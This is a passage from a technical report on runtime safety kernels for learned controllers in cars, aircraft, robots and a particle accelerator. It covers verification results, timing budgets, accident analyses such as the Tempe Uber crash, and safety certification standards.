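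The researchers ran 2,400 simulations in which a car started 10 to 100 m from a stationary vehicle at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of them, they deleted the vehicle from the learned system's detections. Below the speed limit, the kernel did as well as a car that braked from the first moment, so it collided only when a collision was unavoidable. Above the limit, it collided more often than that car. These results support the design but don't confirm the exact limit, because the researchers tested speeds only in steps of 5 m/s. With no tests between 15 and 20 m/s, a true limit of 16.7 m/s would have produced the same pattern.

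The theorem covers only obstacles that the learned system fails to detect and that are stationary or moving away from the car, which excludes a cyclist who rides across the car's path. Suppose a deer jumps in front of the car and the kernel starts to brake. If the learned system then detects the deer, the kernel withdraws its command, even if the car goes on to hit the animal. The car's safety then depends on the learned system's response. Bansal and colleagues chose this rule because hitting the deer may be better than colliding with another vehicle, and the kernel can't determine which is worse.

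### Requesting a new plan before a hard deadline

Perception Simplex can only brake, and it may brake for obstacles that the car would have passed safely. Synergistic Simplex, published in May 2026, is designed to reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the kernel and the learned system exchange information.

If the learned system's command fails the check, the kernel first sends the system the constraint that the command broke, such as the position of an obstacle that the system didn't detect, and requests a new plan. The kernel uses the new plan if it passes the same check, and otherwise brakes.

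Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns a safe action under three assumptions. The check must never approve an unsafe action, the car must start in a recoverable set, where braking can always keep it safe, and the conditions that the kernel's own software needs, such as clear air for the lidar, must hold. Of the three possible results, the original command and the new plan are safe because each has passed the check, and braking is safe by the second assumption.

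The procedure has no time limit, however, so the kernel waits forever if the learned system never responds. The proof also covers only a single state of the car, but the car keeps moving during the wait. A plan that was safe when the kernel requested it may be unsafe when it arrives, so the kernel has to check it against the new state.

With a hard deadline, the wait must end while the car can still stop. The longest allowed wait is therefore the delay the car can tolerate, calculated as for the cart, minus the rest of the reaction time.

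Suppose the car from the simulations is moving at 15 m/s and can detect an obstacle 21 m ahead. It needs 15 m to brake, which leaves 6 m, or 400 ms of travel. Waiting for the lidar, computing and an assumed brake delay of 100 ms take 248 ms in total. This leaves about 150 ms for the request, the answer and the second check, provided the car doesn't accelerate. At 16 m/s almost no time is left, and the kernel has to brake immediately.

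*Perception Simplex* reports that one network in the learned system took 69 ms on average and 129 ms at most, before any planning. If the kernel had to issue a command within 10 ms of receiving the obstacle data, its own decision could take 9.8 ms, leaving 0.2 ms for the learned system to answer a request for a plan. A safer design would send the request and start braking without waiting. If an acceptable plan arrived later, the kernel could release the brake, so a late answer would reduce the vehicle's speed without making it less safe.

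Shoker and colleagues propose a timer that starts the safe action as soon as it expires. Their design also gives the neural network a time limit and accepts a rougher answer when time is short. For example, the network might report an obstacle in time for the car to brake, rather than identify it as an elephant too late. Their paper presents the concept but doesn't evaluate it. It also describes the running times of trained networks as very predictable, which doesn't fit the wide variation in the pendulum experiment.

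Bansal and colleagues tested the request for a new plan in the nuPlan driving simulator, with an undetected obstacle in the car's lane. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the kernel would brake. The result shows that a new plan can avoid a stop, but it doesn't establish how quickly a planner can reliably respond.

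### Letting the kernel use learned lane detection

In the second exchange in Synergistic Simplex, the learned system sends its lane detection to the kernel. Perception Simplex can't tell whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane, so it may brake for a vehicle parked alongside. Synergistic Simplex uses the lane detection to divide the road into zones. The kernel brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores any farther to the side.

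This puts unverified information inside the safety decision. To decide when that is acceptable, the researchers draw the driving software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means a fault in the first can cause a fault in the second. The kernel may use a learned function only if no path of arrows connects it with obstacle detection, in either direction. Lane detection qualifies if it doesn't use the detected obstacles and obstacle detection doesn't use the detected lanes. A program that prepares images for obstacle detection doesn't qualify, because one fault in it could mislead both the learned detector and the kernel.

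The theorem states that if lane detection works and only obstacle detection fails, the kernel still prevents the failure from causing an unsafe command. This conclusion and its use on a car rest on several assumptions:

| Assumption | An example that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Faults spread only along the arrows, each with a certain probability | An overloaded processor delays several functions at once |
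| All paths end in one planning or control function | Another function can apply the brakes by itself |
| The graph has no loops | Obstacle detection uses the previous cycle's plan |
| The sensors work correctly and on time | The lidar skips a scan |
| Obstacles are stationary | A pedestrian steps into the road |
| Lane detection is correct | Snow hides the lane markings |

Bansal and colleagues argue that the last assumption doesn't weaken the guarantee. A car with faulty lane detection may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the kernel does, and Perception Simplex offers no guarantee in that case either. They compare the assumption to the usual one that the brakes work.

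The comparison has a weakness, which their own calculation reveals. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault directly causes an unsafe command, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the kernel. The probability of an unsafe command is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
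- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a kernel

With invented values of f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these probabilities are 20%, 56% and 92%. Perception Simplex would still brake for the missed obstacle, but Synergistic Simplex might place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle. The researchers call the increase in overall risk marginal, which is true only if the two functions rarely fail together.

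Assuming independent failures may be a poor choice for the tested system, because a single driving model, TransFuser++, produced both the obstacle detections and the lane estimates from the same camera and lidar data. The graph test checks for a path between the two functions, so they can pass even if they share a sensor or an earlier stage of processing. If each function fails in one scan in 1,000, both fail together in one scan in a million when the failures are independent, but in one scan in 1,000 when glare from a low sun causes all of them.

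The researchers tested the lane information in CARLA, another driving simulator, on empty streets in daylight and clear weather. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on a clear road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each of two situations.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
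|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

No design caused a collision when the obstacle was in the next lane. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, both kernels stopped the car, which ended the run. Lane information therefore removed most of the needless stops without causing a collision. But the researchers assumed correct lane detection, so they didn't test what happens when it fails. They also tested the two exchanges in separate simulators, because TransFuser++ can't accept constraints from the kernel, and left a joint test to future work.

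### Making the untrusted system supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a kernel with its own perception can work well enough. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to catch hazards in a wide range of conditions. These aims conflict in snow. A simple monitor that brakes when 10% of the lidar points are too close might stop for snowflakes on an empty road. Raising the threshold to 90% may cause it to miss a motorcycle. A program that can tell snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

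Their solution, Certified Control, leaves the perception to the untrusted system but makes it prove its conclusion. To continue driving, the system must send the monitor a certificate, which contains the proposed action and a selection of lidar points. The lidar signs each point with a cryptographic code, so the untrusted system can leave points out but can't invent them. The monitor then makes three checks:

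- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are below a set limit.

Suppose the gap limit is 10 cm and a motorcycle 70 cm wide is within the stopping distance. If the certificate includes any point on the motorcycle, it fails the distance check. If the system leaves out all the motorcycle's points, the certificate has a 70 cm gap and fails the third check. Scattered snowflakes leave only small gaps, so the certificate still passes without them. The system can use any method to recognise snow, including a neural network, because at worst, a mistake makes the certificate fail.

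The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then made the untrusted system wrongly filter out plastic cables representing fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the code that filters snow and builds the certificate. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and used an automatic prover to check the argument about gaps for up to 100 points.

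The tests don't include a reaction time, and the model car's lidar didn't sign its points. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 ms with a secret key shared by the lidar and the monitor. The fastest public-key method took 18.1 ms, and RSA, a common one, took 506 ms. A grid of points 10 cm apart over a lane section 3 m wide and 1.5 m high has 496 points, which would take about 7 ms with a shared key if the time grows in proportion to the number of points. So the signing method alone can determine whether the monitor meets a 10 ms deadline.

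The monitor's decision also depends on how recent the certificate's data is. If the lidar scans every 100 ms and the untrusted system needs 130 ms to build a certificate, the monitor may rely on a view of the road that is 230 ms old. The stopping distance in the check has to allow for this delay. The certificate's listed contents don't include a time stamp, so a finished design would also need a way to reject old points recorded when the road was empty. If no valid certificate arrives in time, the monitor must brake, even when the only fault is a bug in the untrusted system.

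Like the lidar algorithm, Certified Control can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall but very thin obstacle that fits between the lidar points.

### The dispute over learned perception in the kernel

Lui Sha and several of his colleagues have proposed safety kernels that exclude learned perception and one that allows it. Perception Simplex keeps neural networks out of the kernel because they learn correlations from examples, and engineers can't establish in advance which inputs will lead to a wrong answer. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same rule to an air taxi. It requires that engineers be able to analyse and verify all software in the safety layer completely, so it uses a geometric lidar algorithm to look for obstacles on the landing site. Synergistic Simplex accepts a learned function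 in the kernel if that function is independent of the one the kernel supervises.

Exclusion has the better safety evidence. The lidar algorithm has a proof with stated limits, and the Waymo data didn't contradict it. The weakness of exclusion is performance. Perception Simplex completed only one of ten routes past a harmless obstacle, which supports Jackson and colleagues' doubts about simple perception. Stopping so often can also be dangerous, since other drivers don't expect a car to brake on an open road.

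Conditional use clearly performed better, completing seven routes instead of one. The evidence for its safety is a theorem that assumes the learned function works, plus ten successful simulated runs with an obstacle in the car's lane. By the calculation in the previous section, ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. There is no evidence on how often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together on real roads. To support a rate below one in a million scans, engineers would need three million independent scans without a joint failure. A lidar with ten scans a second records that many in 83 hours, but successive scans are far from independent.

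Certificates might avoid the need for this evidence. Jackson and colleagues designed one for lane detection. The untrusted system supplies a camera image and the positions of the lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses simple image processing to check that they match markings in the image. On recorded drives with the driver-assistance system openpilot, it caught several lane-detection failures. A kernel like Synergistic Simplex could use lane information only when it passes such a check, and otherwise brake for every obstacle, as Perception Simplex does. But the researchers haven't yet formally verified the monitor, and lane lines that follow old markings at a roadworks site might pass both checks.

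## The record of deployed systems and accidents

Tests can't cover situations that engineers didn't think of or show whether users will leave a machine's protection switched on, but operating the machine can reveal both. Since 2014, the F-16 fighter has carried a system that works much like a safety kernel.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, pulls it up and hands control back. The pilot is the untrusted controller, and the autopilot is the backup controller. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* lists the parts such a system needs: a navigation system to locate the aircraft over a digital map of terrain heights, algorithms to determine whether and how soon it would hit the ground, and an autopilot to fly the escape. According to *NASA Pioneers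 Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the F-16's computer calculates the time left before impact and then triggers the manoeuvre.

A simplified calculation shows when the autopilot has to take over. Suppose that an aircraft is diving at speed v and angle γ. The autopilot needs a time t to roll the aircraft upright, then pulls it round a circular arc with acceleration a. The recovery uses up a height of

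vt sin γ + (v²/a)(1 − cos γ)

In a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s, with t = 1 s and a = 40 m/s², the aircraft loses 125 + 209 = 334 m of altitude before it levels out. With a 50 m safety buffer, the autopilot has to take over at a height of 384 m above flat ground. This is the same rule as for the cart and the wall, with a pull-up instead of braking.

The F-22 carries a simpler version of the software, which took over from a pilot above the Pacific in March 2021. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that it did so at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and a speed of about 800 mph. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water, so it lost about 850 m of height during the recovery. It was initially descending at about 240 m per second, so a 10 ms delay would have used only 2.4 m of height, and a faster processor would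 have made almost no difference.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that a warning couldn't save an unconscious pilot, and that warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the system off. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. If the pilot in the example needs two seconds, the warning must sound 250 m higher, at 634 m, where a pilot diving on purpose may still be in control. An automatic recovery can wait until the last safe moment, so it interrupts fewer pilots who don't need help.

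The developers therefore required the system to be "nuisance free". An evaluation of a light-aircraft version for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines nuisance broadly to include any inappropriate intervention by the system or restriction of the pilot. On the F-35, the system first prompts the pilot and takes control only if there is no response (Host, *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*). The pilot can also override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. This limits the harm from a false activation, but a disoriented pilot could override a correct one. Researchers are still working on preventing nuisances. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) tries to do this with the barrier conditions that safety filters use.

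Before the system entered service, test pilots flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/n rule, this record is consistent with a failure rate as high as one in about 560 recoveries.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped to develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of the pilots was flying an F-16 when he lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre in May 2016. The page is undated, and Popular Science gave the same number of pilots in 2022, so the count may leave out later saves.

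These pilots were human, and only some of the evidence applies to AI. The decision rule still applies because it depends on the aircraft's motion and the terrain, not on why the aircraft is diving. *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations* (Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, 2015) reports flight tests of such a system on a small uncrewed aircraft.

The number of saves is much weaker evidence of how well the system would protect an aircraft flown by a neural network. Human pilots rarely fly into the ground, and Auto GCAS has saved about one aircraft a year. If one recovery in 560 failed, the whole fleet would lose an aircraft about once in 560 years. A faulty network might need ten recoveries a day, and the same failure rate would then destroy an aircraft every eight weeks. The network might also dive at angles and speeds that no human pilot would reach.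 An AI version would also have to remove the pilot's override, because a kernel isn't isolated from an untrusted controller that can switch it off. The F-22's system has a similar weakness, because the pilot sets the minimum altitude it enforces.

### A proton beam that stops in microseconds

Some deployed systems react far faster than 10 ms. The European Spallation Source (ESS), a research facility in Lund, Sweden, accelerates pulses of protons along a 600 m line towards a tungsten target. *The ESS Fast Beam Interlock System* (Gabourin, Pavinato et al., 2022) states that a stray beam can melt copper or steel in less than 5 microseconds. A later ESS poster, *Modular Hardware, Firmware, and Control-System Integration* (Pavinato, Nordt et al., 2026), gives the time to damage as tens of microseconds. By either figure, a kernel that took 10 ms to respond would be more than a hundred times too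 slow.

The Fast Beam Interlock System monitors about 250 sensor systems and stops the beam if any of them indicates a problem. For the first part of the accelerator, its designers allowed 5 microseconds between a request from the beam current monitor and the triggering of the actuators. Gabourin and colleagues measured this time in several operating modes and found that the system met the limit. They don't report the number of measurements or the longest time. The limit excludes the time the monitor needs to detect a fault and the time the actuators need to remove the beam.

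Such speed is possible partly because the beam monitor measures the hazard directly, as the current sensors on the electric motor do. Most signals reaching the interlock have only two values, OK and not OK. *Hardware integrity assessment of the distributed Fast Beam Interlock System* (Weng, Rejzek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the interlock treats a faulty signal, such as one from a disconnected cable, as not OK. Programmable logic can combine hundreds of such signals at once. Travel time then becomes a noticeable part of the delay, since a signal takes about 3 microseconds to travel 600 m through an optical fibre.

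The other reason is that the machine has a simple safe state, with the beam off. Switching the beam off is safe at any moment, and the kernel doesn't have to predict a braking distance. If the beam doesn't stop after the first command, the interlock also cuts the high voltage that draws protons from their source.

Weng and colleagues calculated a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the interlock, just below its limit of 10⁻⁷. That is one failure in almost 1,300 years. They based the figure on component failure rates and assumed that engineers test the system once a year. It covers random hardware faults but not mistakes in the logic. Gabourin and colleagues found and fixed some minor logic mistakes during the first phase of commissioning.

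Even a response within microseconds can be too slow. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some failures develop faster than any system could detect them and remove the beam, according to CERN Courier. Engineers protect against these with absorbers and collimators, which are solid blocks close to the beam that catch stray particles. Only passive barriers like these can protect against hazards that develop too fast for any safety kernel.

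### The Tempe crash

The fatal crash that Shoker and colleagues describe happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car with Uber's automated driving system struck a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in more detail from the car's data.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
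|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 44.7 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | The system detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The object is fully in the car's path, and the system recognises an emergency |
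| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, even though it had tracked her for more than four seconds.

After the system detected the emergency, it did nothing for one second. Uber designed this delay, which it called "action suppression", to prevent violent braking after false alarms. It gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had spent most of the last six seconds looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce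 its severity.

Uber's software also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If the system could not avoid a collision within these limits, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

The NTSB's speeds can be used to estimate what a kernel could have changed. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency, and about 28 m away 0.3 s earlier. Police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. The table assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly.

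| Braking begins | Deceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s before impact | 9 m/s² | Stops 6.8 m short |
| 1.5 s before impact | 7 m/s² | Stops 0.7 m short |
| 1.2 s before impact | 9 m/s² | Stops 1.6 m short |
| 1.2 s before impact | 7 m/s² | Hits at 18 mph |
| 0.2 s before impact | 9 m/s² | Hits at 36 mph |

The car travelled almost 19 m during the one-second delay, and would have travelled 19 cm during a 10 ms check. If a kernel had started to brake at 1.2 s, it would have had room for a total delay of only about 80 ms, including the time for the brakes to grip. Starting at 1.5 s would have raised this to 350 ms, so earlier recognition would have helped far more than faster computing. The kernel would also have needed authority to brake hard. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, braking from 1.2 s would still have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph.

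Whether a kernel would have braked 1.5 s before the impact depends on its perception. A kernel that used Uber's classifications and predicted paths would have made the same mistake. One like Perception Simplex, which detects obstacles without classifying them, could have braked once the pedestrian was partly in the lane. To brake earlier, it would also have had to track moving objects. The car was 74 m away 3.9 s before the impact and could have stopped in about 22 m. But a kernel that brakes for everyone who walks towards a lane would stop often, and Uber had added its delay because of false alarms.

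The car already had an independent safety system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. A safety kernel needs a rule that gives its own command priority.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 s before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The real result might have been worse, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and the car was travelling at close to 43 mph, the highest speed for which the pedestrian function was designed. The NTSB concluded that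 switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made the system available during automated driving, which suggests that the conflicts were solvable.

A kernel would not have fixed the other problems the NTSB criticised. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, rarely checked whether the remaining operator was paying attention, and had an inadequate safety culture.

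### When an intervention does harm

Action suppression, itself a protective function, blocked necessary braking. A kernel can also cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. In both cases, a single faulty sensor had indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Comparing its readings with those of the aircraft's second sensor would have shown that the two disagreed.

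A car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The count alone doesn't show how many of those test cars had braked unexpectedly, so it doesn't measure how dangerous needless braking is.

A needless beam stop at ESS harms nobody, but it reduces operating time. *The ESS Fast Beam Interlock System* (Pavinato, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) analyses 91 days of commissioning, during which the interlock stopped the beam about 4,300 times. Close to 30% of the stops were intentional. The paper attributes about 3,200 stops, or one every 41 minutes, to inconsistent inputs, although some of these came from planned tests of the protection system. Stops triggered by the interlock took up 17% of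 the time.

Pavinato and colleagues propose that some interlock inputs release the beam automatically once the fault has cleared, instead of needing an operator to reset them, as they do now. This shortens needless stops without making the interlock less sensitive or delaying necessary stops. It works because the beam can restart as easily as it stops, which isn't true of a car on a motorway or a robot halfway through lifting a load.

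### Machines that can't simply stop

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping an industrial robot midway through an action can create a risk. If an arm is pouring molten metal, for example, freezing it may leave the metal flowing, so it may be safer to tilt the ladle back first. Gill-Lakhowal recommends defining an approved way to exit each action, and testing it by withdrawing, at random moments, the robot's permission to act.

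Such tests need many repetitions. If a stop is dangerous during only half a second of a 20-second cycle, or 2.5% of it, then by the 3/n rule engineers need about 120 random stops for a 95% chance of hitting that half second at least once. They can save time by also timing some stops for the moments they consider most dangerous.

A balancing robot is harder to stop safely because its motors keep it upright. Suppose a humanoid behaves like a pendulum 1 m long, and its joints lock in the middle of a step with a balance error of 3 degrees. By the formula for the balancing rod, the error grows to about 14 degrees in half a second, and the robot falls. A kernel that cuts the power may therefore drop a heavy machine on the person it was meant to protect. The backup controller has to bring the robot to a stable stance or lower it to the ground. This takes working motors, power and a sound estimate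 of the robot's balance, so the emergency stop can't disconnect everything until the robot is down.

An aircraft can't stop in the air. Auto GCAS returns it to a safe path and then gives control back, which works if the pilot has recovered. If a faulty neural network is flying instead, it may dive again at once. A kernel for such an aircraft would also need a backup that can fly to an airfield and land, a much larger program than one that only rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The recoverable set would then depend on fuel, weather and the distance to a runway as well as on height and speed.

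### What field counts leave out

Even the number of saves is disputed. The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves by the F-22's system. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts only one, based on an analysis by a Defense Department safety office. In one disputed case, the pilot heard an alert and recovered the aircraft without automatic control. Calling this a save means judging what the pilot would have done without the alert. Lockheed Martin couldn't carry out its usual analysis of the three events because the F-22 had recorded too little data.

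The count of twelve saved pilots is also hard to judge without knowing how many needed saving. It doesn't include crashes that the system failed to prevent, nuisance activations, or flights on which the pilot had switched it off. Popular Science reported that only about two-thirds of the F-16s had the system.

Accident rates can be more informative. The developers of Auto GCAS realised that the older warning systems weren't enough because accidents per flight hour hadn't changed after those systems were introduced. The same comparison could test Auto GCAS, given the equipped aircraft's flight hours and number of ground collisions. By the 3/n rule, a period without ground collisions would be good evidence of an improvement if at least three would have been expected at the old rate.

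Published accident totals are often too broad to show the effect of a single safety system. The Air Force Safety Center's *USAF Aviation Class A Summary* (2026) shows that the Air Force lost between 0.42 and 1.48 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours each year from 2016 to 2026. These rates cover many types of aircraft and many causes, so the effect of a system that saves about one aircraft a year can't be distinguished from the yearly variation.

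A system can also run for many hours and rarely encounter a particular hazard. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, or 560,000 miles at 11.2 miles a trip. Few of those trips can have included a pedestrian crossing in front of the car at night, since city officials later counted only 66 pedestrians in a whole day along that part of the road. The relevant measure of exposure is the number of such crossings the cars encountered, which nobody recorded.

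Investigations also introduce a selection effect because they begin with a crash. The NTSB could establish what action suppression did in Tempe, but it couldn't determine from one crash how often the delay had prevented needless braking on earlier trips, or how often it had held up necessary braking without an accident. To compare the two, Uber would have had to log every activation and have someone judge whether braking had been necessary each time.

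The ESS interlock comes closer to this. Each unit keeps a time-stamped record of the latest 1,023 events, and Pavinato and colleagues used these records to trace stops to their inputs. But they studied a machine under construction whose configuration changed often, so the rate of stops may be very different in normal operation. The F-16 record has the same problem. In 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in service, so the saves since 2014 come from more than one version of the software.

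## What certification checks

Manufacturers can have a machine's safety functions assessed before they sell it, without waiting for decades of accident data. An assessor examines the evidence for each safety function, a single protective task such as stopping a carriage before it reaches a barrier. If the evidence meets a published standard, the assessor issues a certificate for a particular version of the machine under stated conditions of use.

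The standards that matter most for safety kernels are IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, ISO 13849 for machinery, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and ASTM F3269 for runtime assurance in aircraft. The designer has to derive a time limit from the hazard, as none of these standards prescribes a response time of 10 ms. The assessor then checks the derivation and the evidence that the machine meets the limit.

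### One kernel through an assessment

Suppose the carriage's manufacturer applies for a certificate for its kernel.

| Question | Document or test | Answer for the carriage |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong? | Hazard analysis | The carriage breaks through the barrier and hits a person |
| What must the kernel do, and by when? | Safety requirements specification | Make the brake grip within 85 ms |
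| Can another part corrupt or delay the kernel? | Architecture description and analysis of shared parts | The network has no access to the kernel's memory or processor |
| Is the response always on time? | Timing analysis and measurements | The whole chain takes at most 80 ms |
| What happens when parts fail? | Fault-injection report | The carriage stops after each injected fault |
| Is the evidence sound? | Independent assessor's report | The assessor accepts it or lists gaps |
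| Does it still hold after an update? | Impact analysis and change record | New network: yes. New processor: repeat the timing analysis |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. For each command, engineers ask what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, too early or late, or too short or long. A late command to the carriage's brake can be as dangerous as a missing one, so the requirement needs a time limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA to flight tests of a neural network with runtime assurance on a full-scale aircraft, and identifies hazards, unsafe commands, scenarios and safety requirements to guide later testing. The paper proposes extending the analysis to more accompanying aircraft and a wider range of operating conditions.

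The time limit for the carriage follows from its margin. If the designers keep 13 cm free beyond the braking distance, and the network accelerates the carriage at 2 m/s² from a speed of 1 m/s, the carriage uses up this margin in about 85 ms. The chain described in the first section takes 80 ms, so it meets the limit with about 5 ms to spare.

The assessor then checks that each part of the 80 ms is a worst-case figure. The kernel's 1 ms must come from a worst-case execution time analysis of the exact program and processor. The brake's 45 ms must come from measurements on a hot, worn brake, because a new one may grip sooner.

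For the fault-injection report, engineers might freeze the position reading while the carriage moves, stop the kernel's clock, flood its network connection and unplug the brake cable. They record whether the carriage stops and how long it takes.

How independent the assessor must be depends on the risk. Under IEC 61508, another person in the same company may be enough for the least critical functions, but the most critical ones need an assessor from a separate organisation. IEC 62061, a related machinery standard, now has similar independence requirements for the people who verify the software and validate the finished system (IEC, 2026).

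Every later change needs an impact analysis, which lists the evidence that the change invalidates. Retraining the network should invalidate none of it, because the safety argument doesn't depend on the network. For the small rover from the laboratory experiments, retraining would invalidate some evidence, because the size of the rover's side zones relied on the network's own speed limit. A faster processor invalidates the carriage's timing evidence, even if the check takes less time on average.

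### Failure-rate targets

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL), from a to e. For functions that a machine needs often or continuously, each level sets an upper limit on dangerous failures per hour.

| ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
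| PL a | – | below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| PL b | SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| PL c | SIL 1 | below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| PL d | SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| PL e | SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| – | SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

IEC 61508 has a second scale for functions needed no more than once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. This scale limits the probability that such a function fails when needed.

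ISO 13849 offers a simple way to choose the required performance level (PL), based on the severity of injury, exposure to the hazard and the chance of escape. The carriage could cause serious injury, and people often stand behind the barrier, but they can usually step aside when they hear it coming. The required level is therefore PL d. If they couldn't step aside, it would be PL e.

The designer then adds up the failure rates of the parts. Suppose the position sensor has 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the kernel's electronics 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the brake 2 × 10⁻⁶. The total of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is five times the limit for PL d. If self-tests detect 90% of these failures and a second brake then stops the carriage, the rate of undetected failures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is low enough.

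Besides a low failure rate, ISO 13849 requires a PL d function to have either two channels, so that no single fault disables it, or one channel that the machine tests regularly. The machine must test a single channel much more often than it needs the function. Alternatively, it can test the channel each time it needs the function, provided that it can detect a fault and stop before anyone reaches the hazard. This condition limits the response time, but the limit depends on the machine.

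These rates count only random hardware failures, such as a broken wire. A programming error is a systematic failure, which occurs whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, so engineers can't calculate its rate from component data. The standards address such errors with rules for specification, coding, review and testing, which become stricter at higher levels. If the kernel's program sometimes takes 12 ms instead of 10, that is also a systematic failure. The calculated 5 × 10⁻⁷ doesn't include it, so a kernel could meet its failure-rate target and still miss deadlines every day.

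### Time limits and interference in road vehicles

ISO 26262 comes closest to a general rule for response times. Its fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take less time than this interval.

Suppose a fault in a car's steering motor could push the car out of its lane after 200 ms. A kernel checks the motor every 10 ms and, to avoid false alarms, intervenes only after three bad checks in a row, so it may need 30 ms to detect the fault. If the motor then takes 90 ms to reach a safe state, the total is 120 ms, which is under the 200 ms limit. If the kernel waited for 15 bad checks, the total would be 240 ms, and the car could leave its lane. When a vehicle can't reach a safe state in time, the designer must provide an emergency mode that keeps it safe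 until it does.

The interval starts with a fault, but a neural network can miss a cyclist even when every component works as designed. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains what three vehicle standards cover. ISO 26262 covers systematic and random hardware faults, while ISO 21448 covers the limitations of functions that use complex sensors, such as cameras and lidar. Engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 with the other two to cover the AI system and its models.

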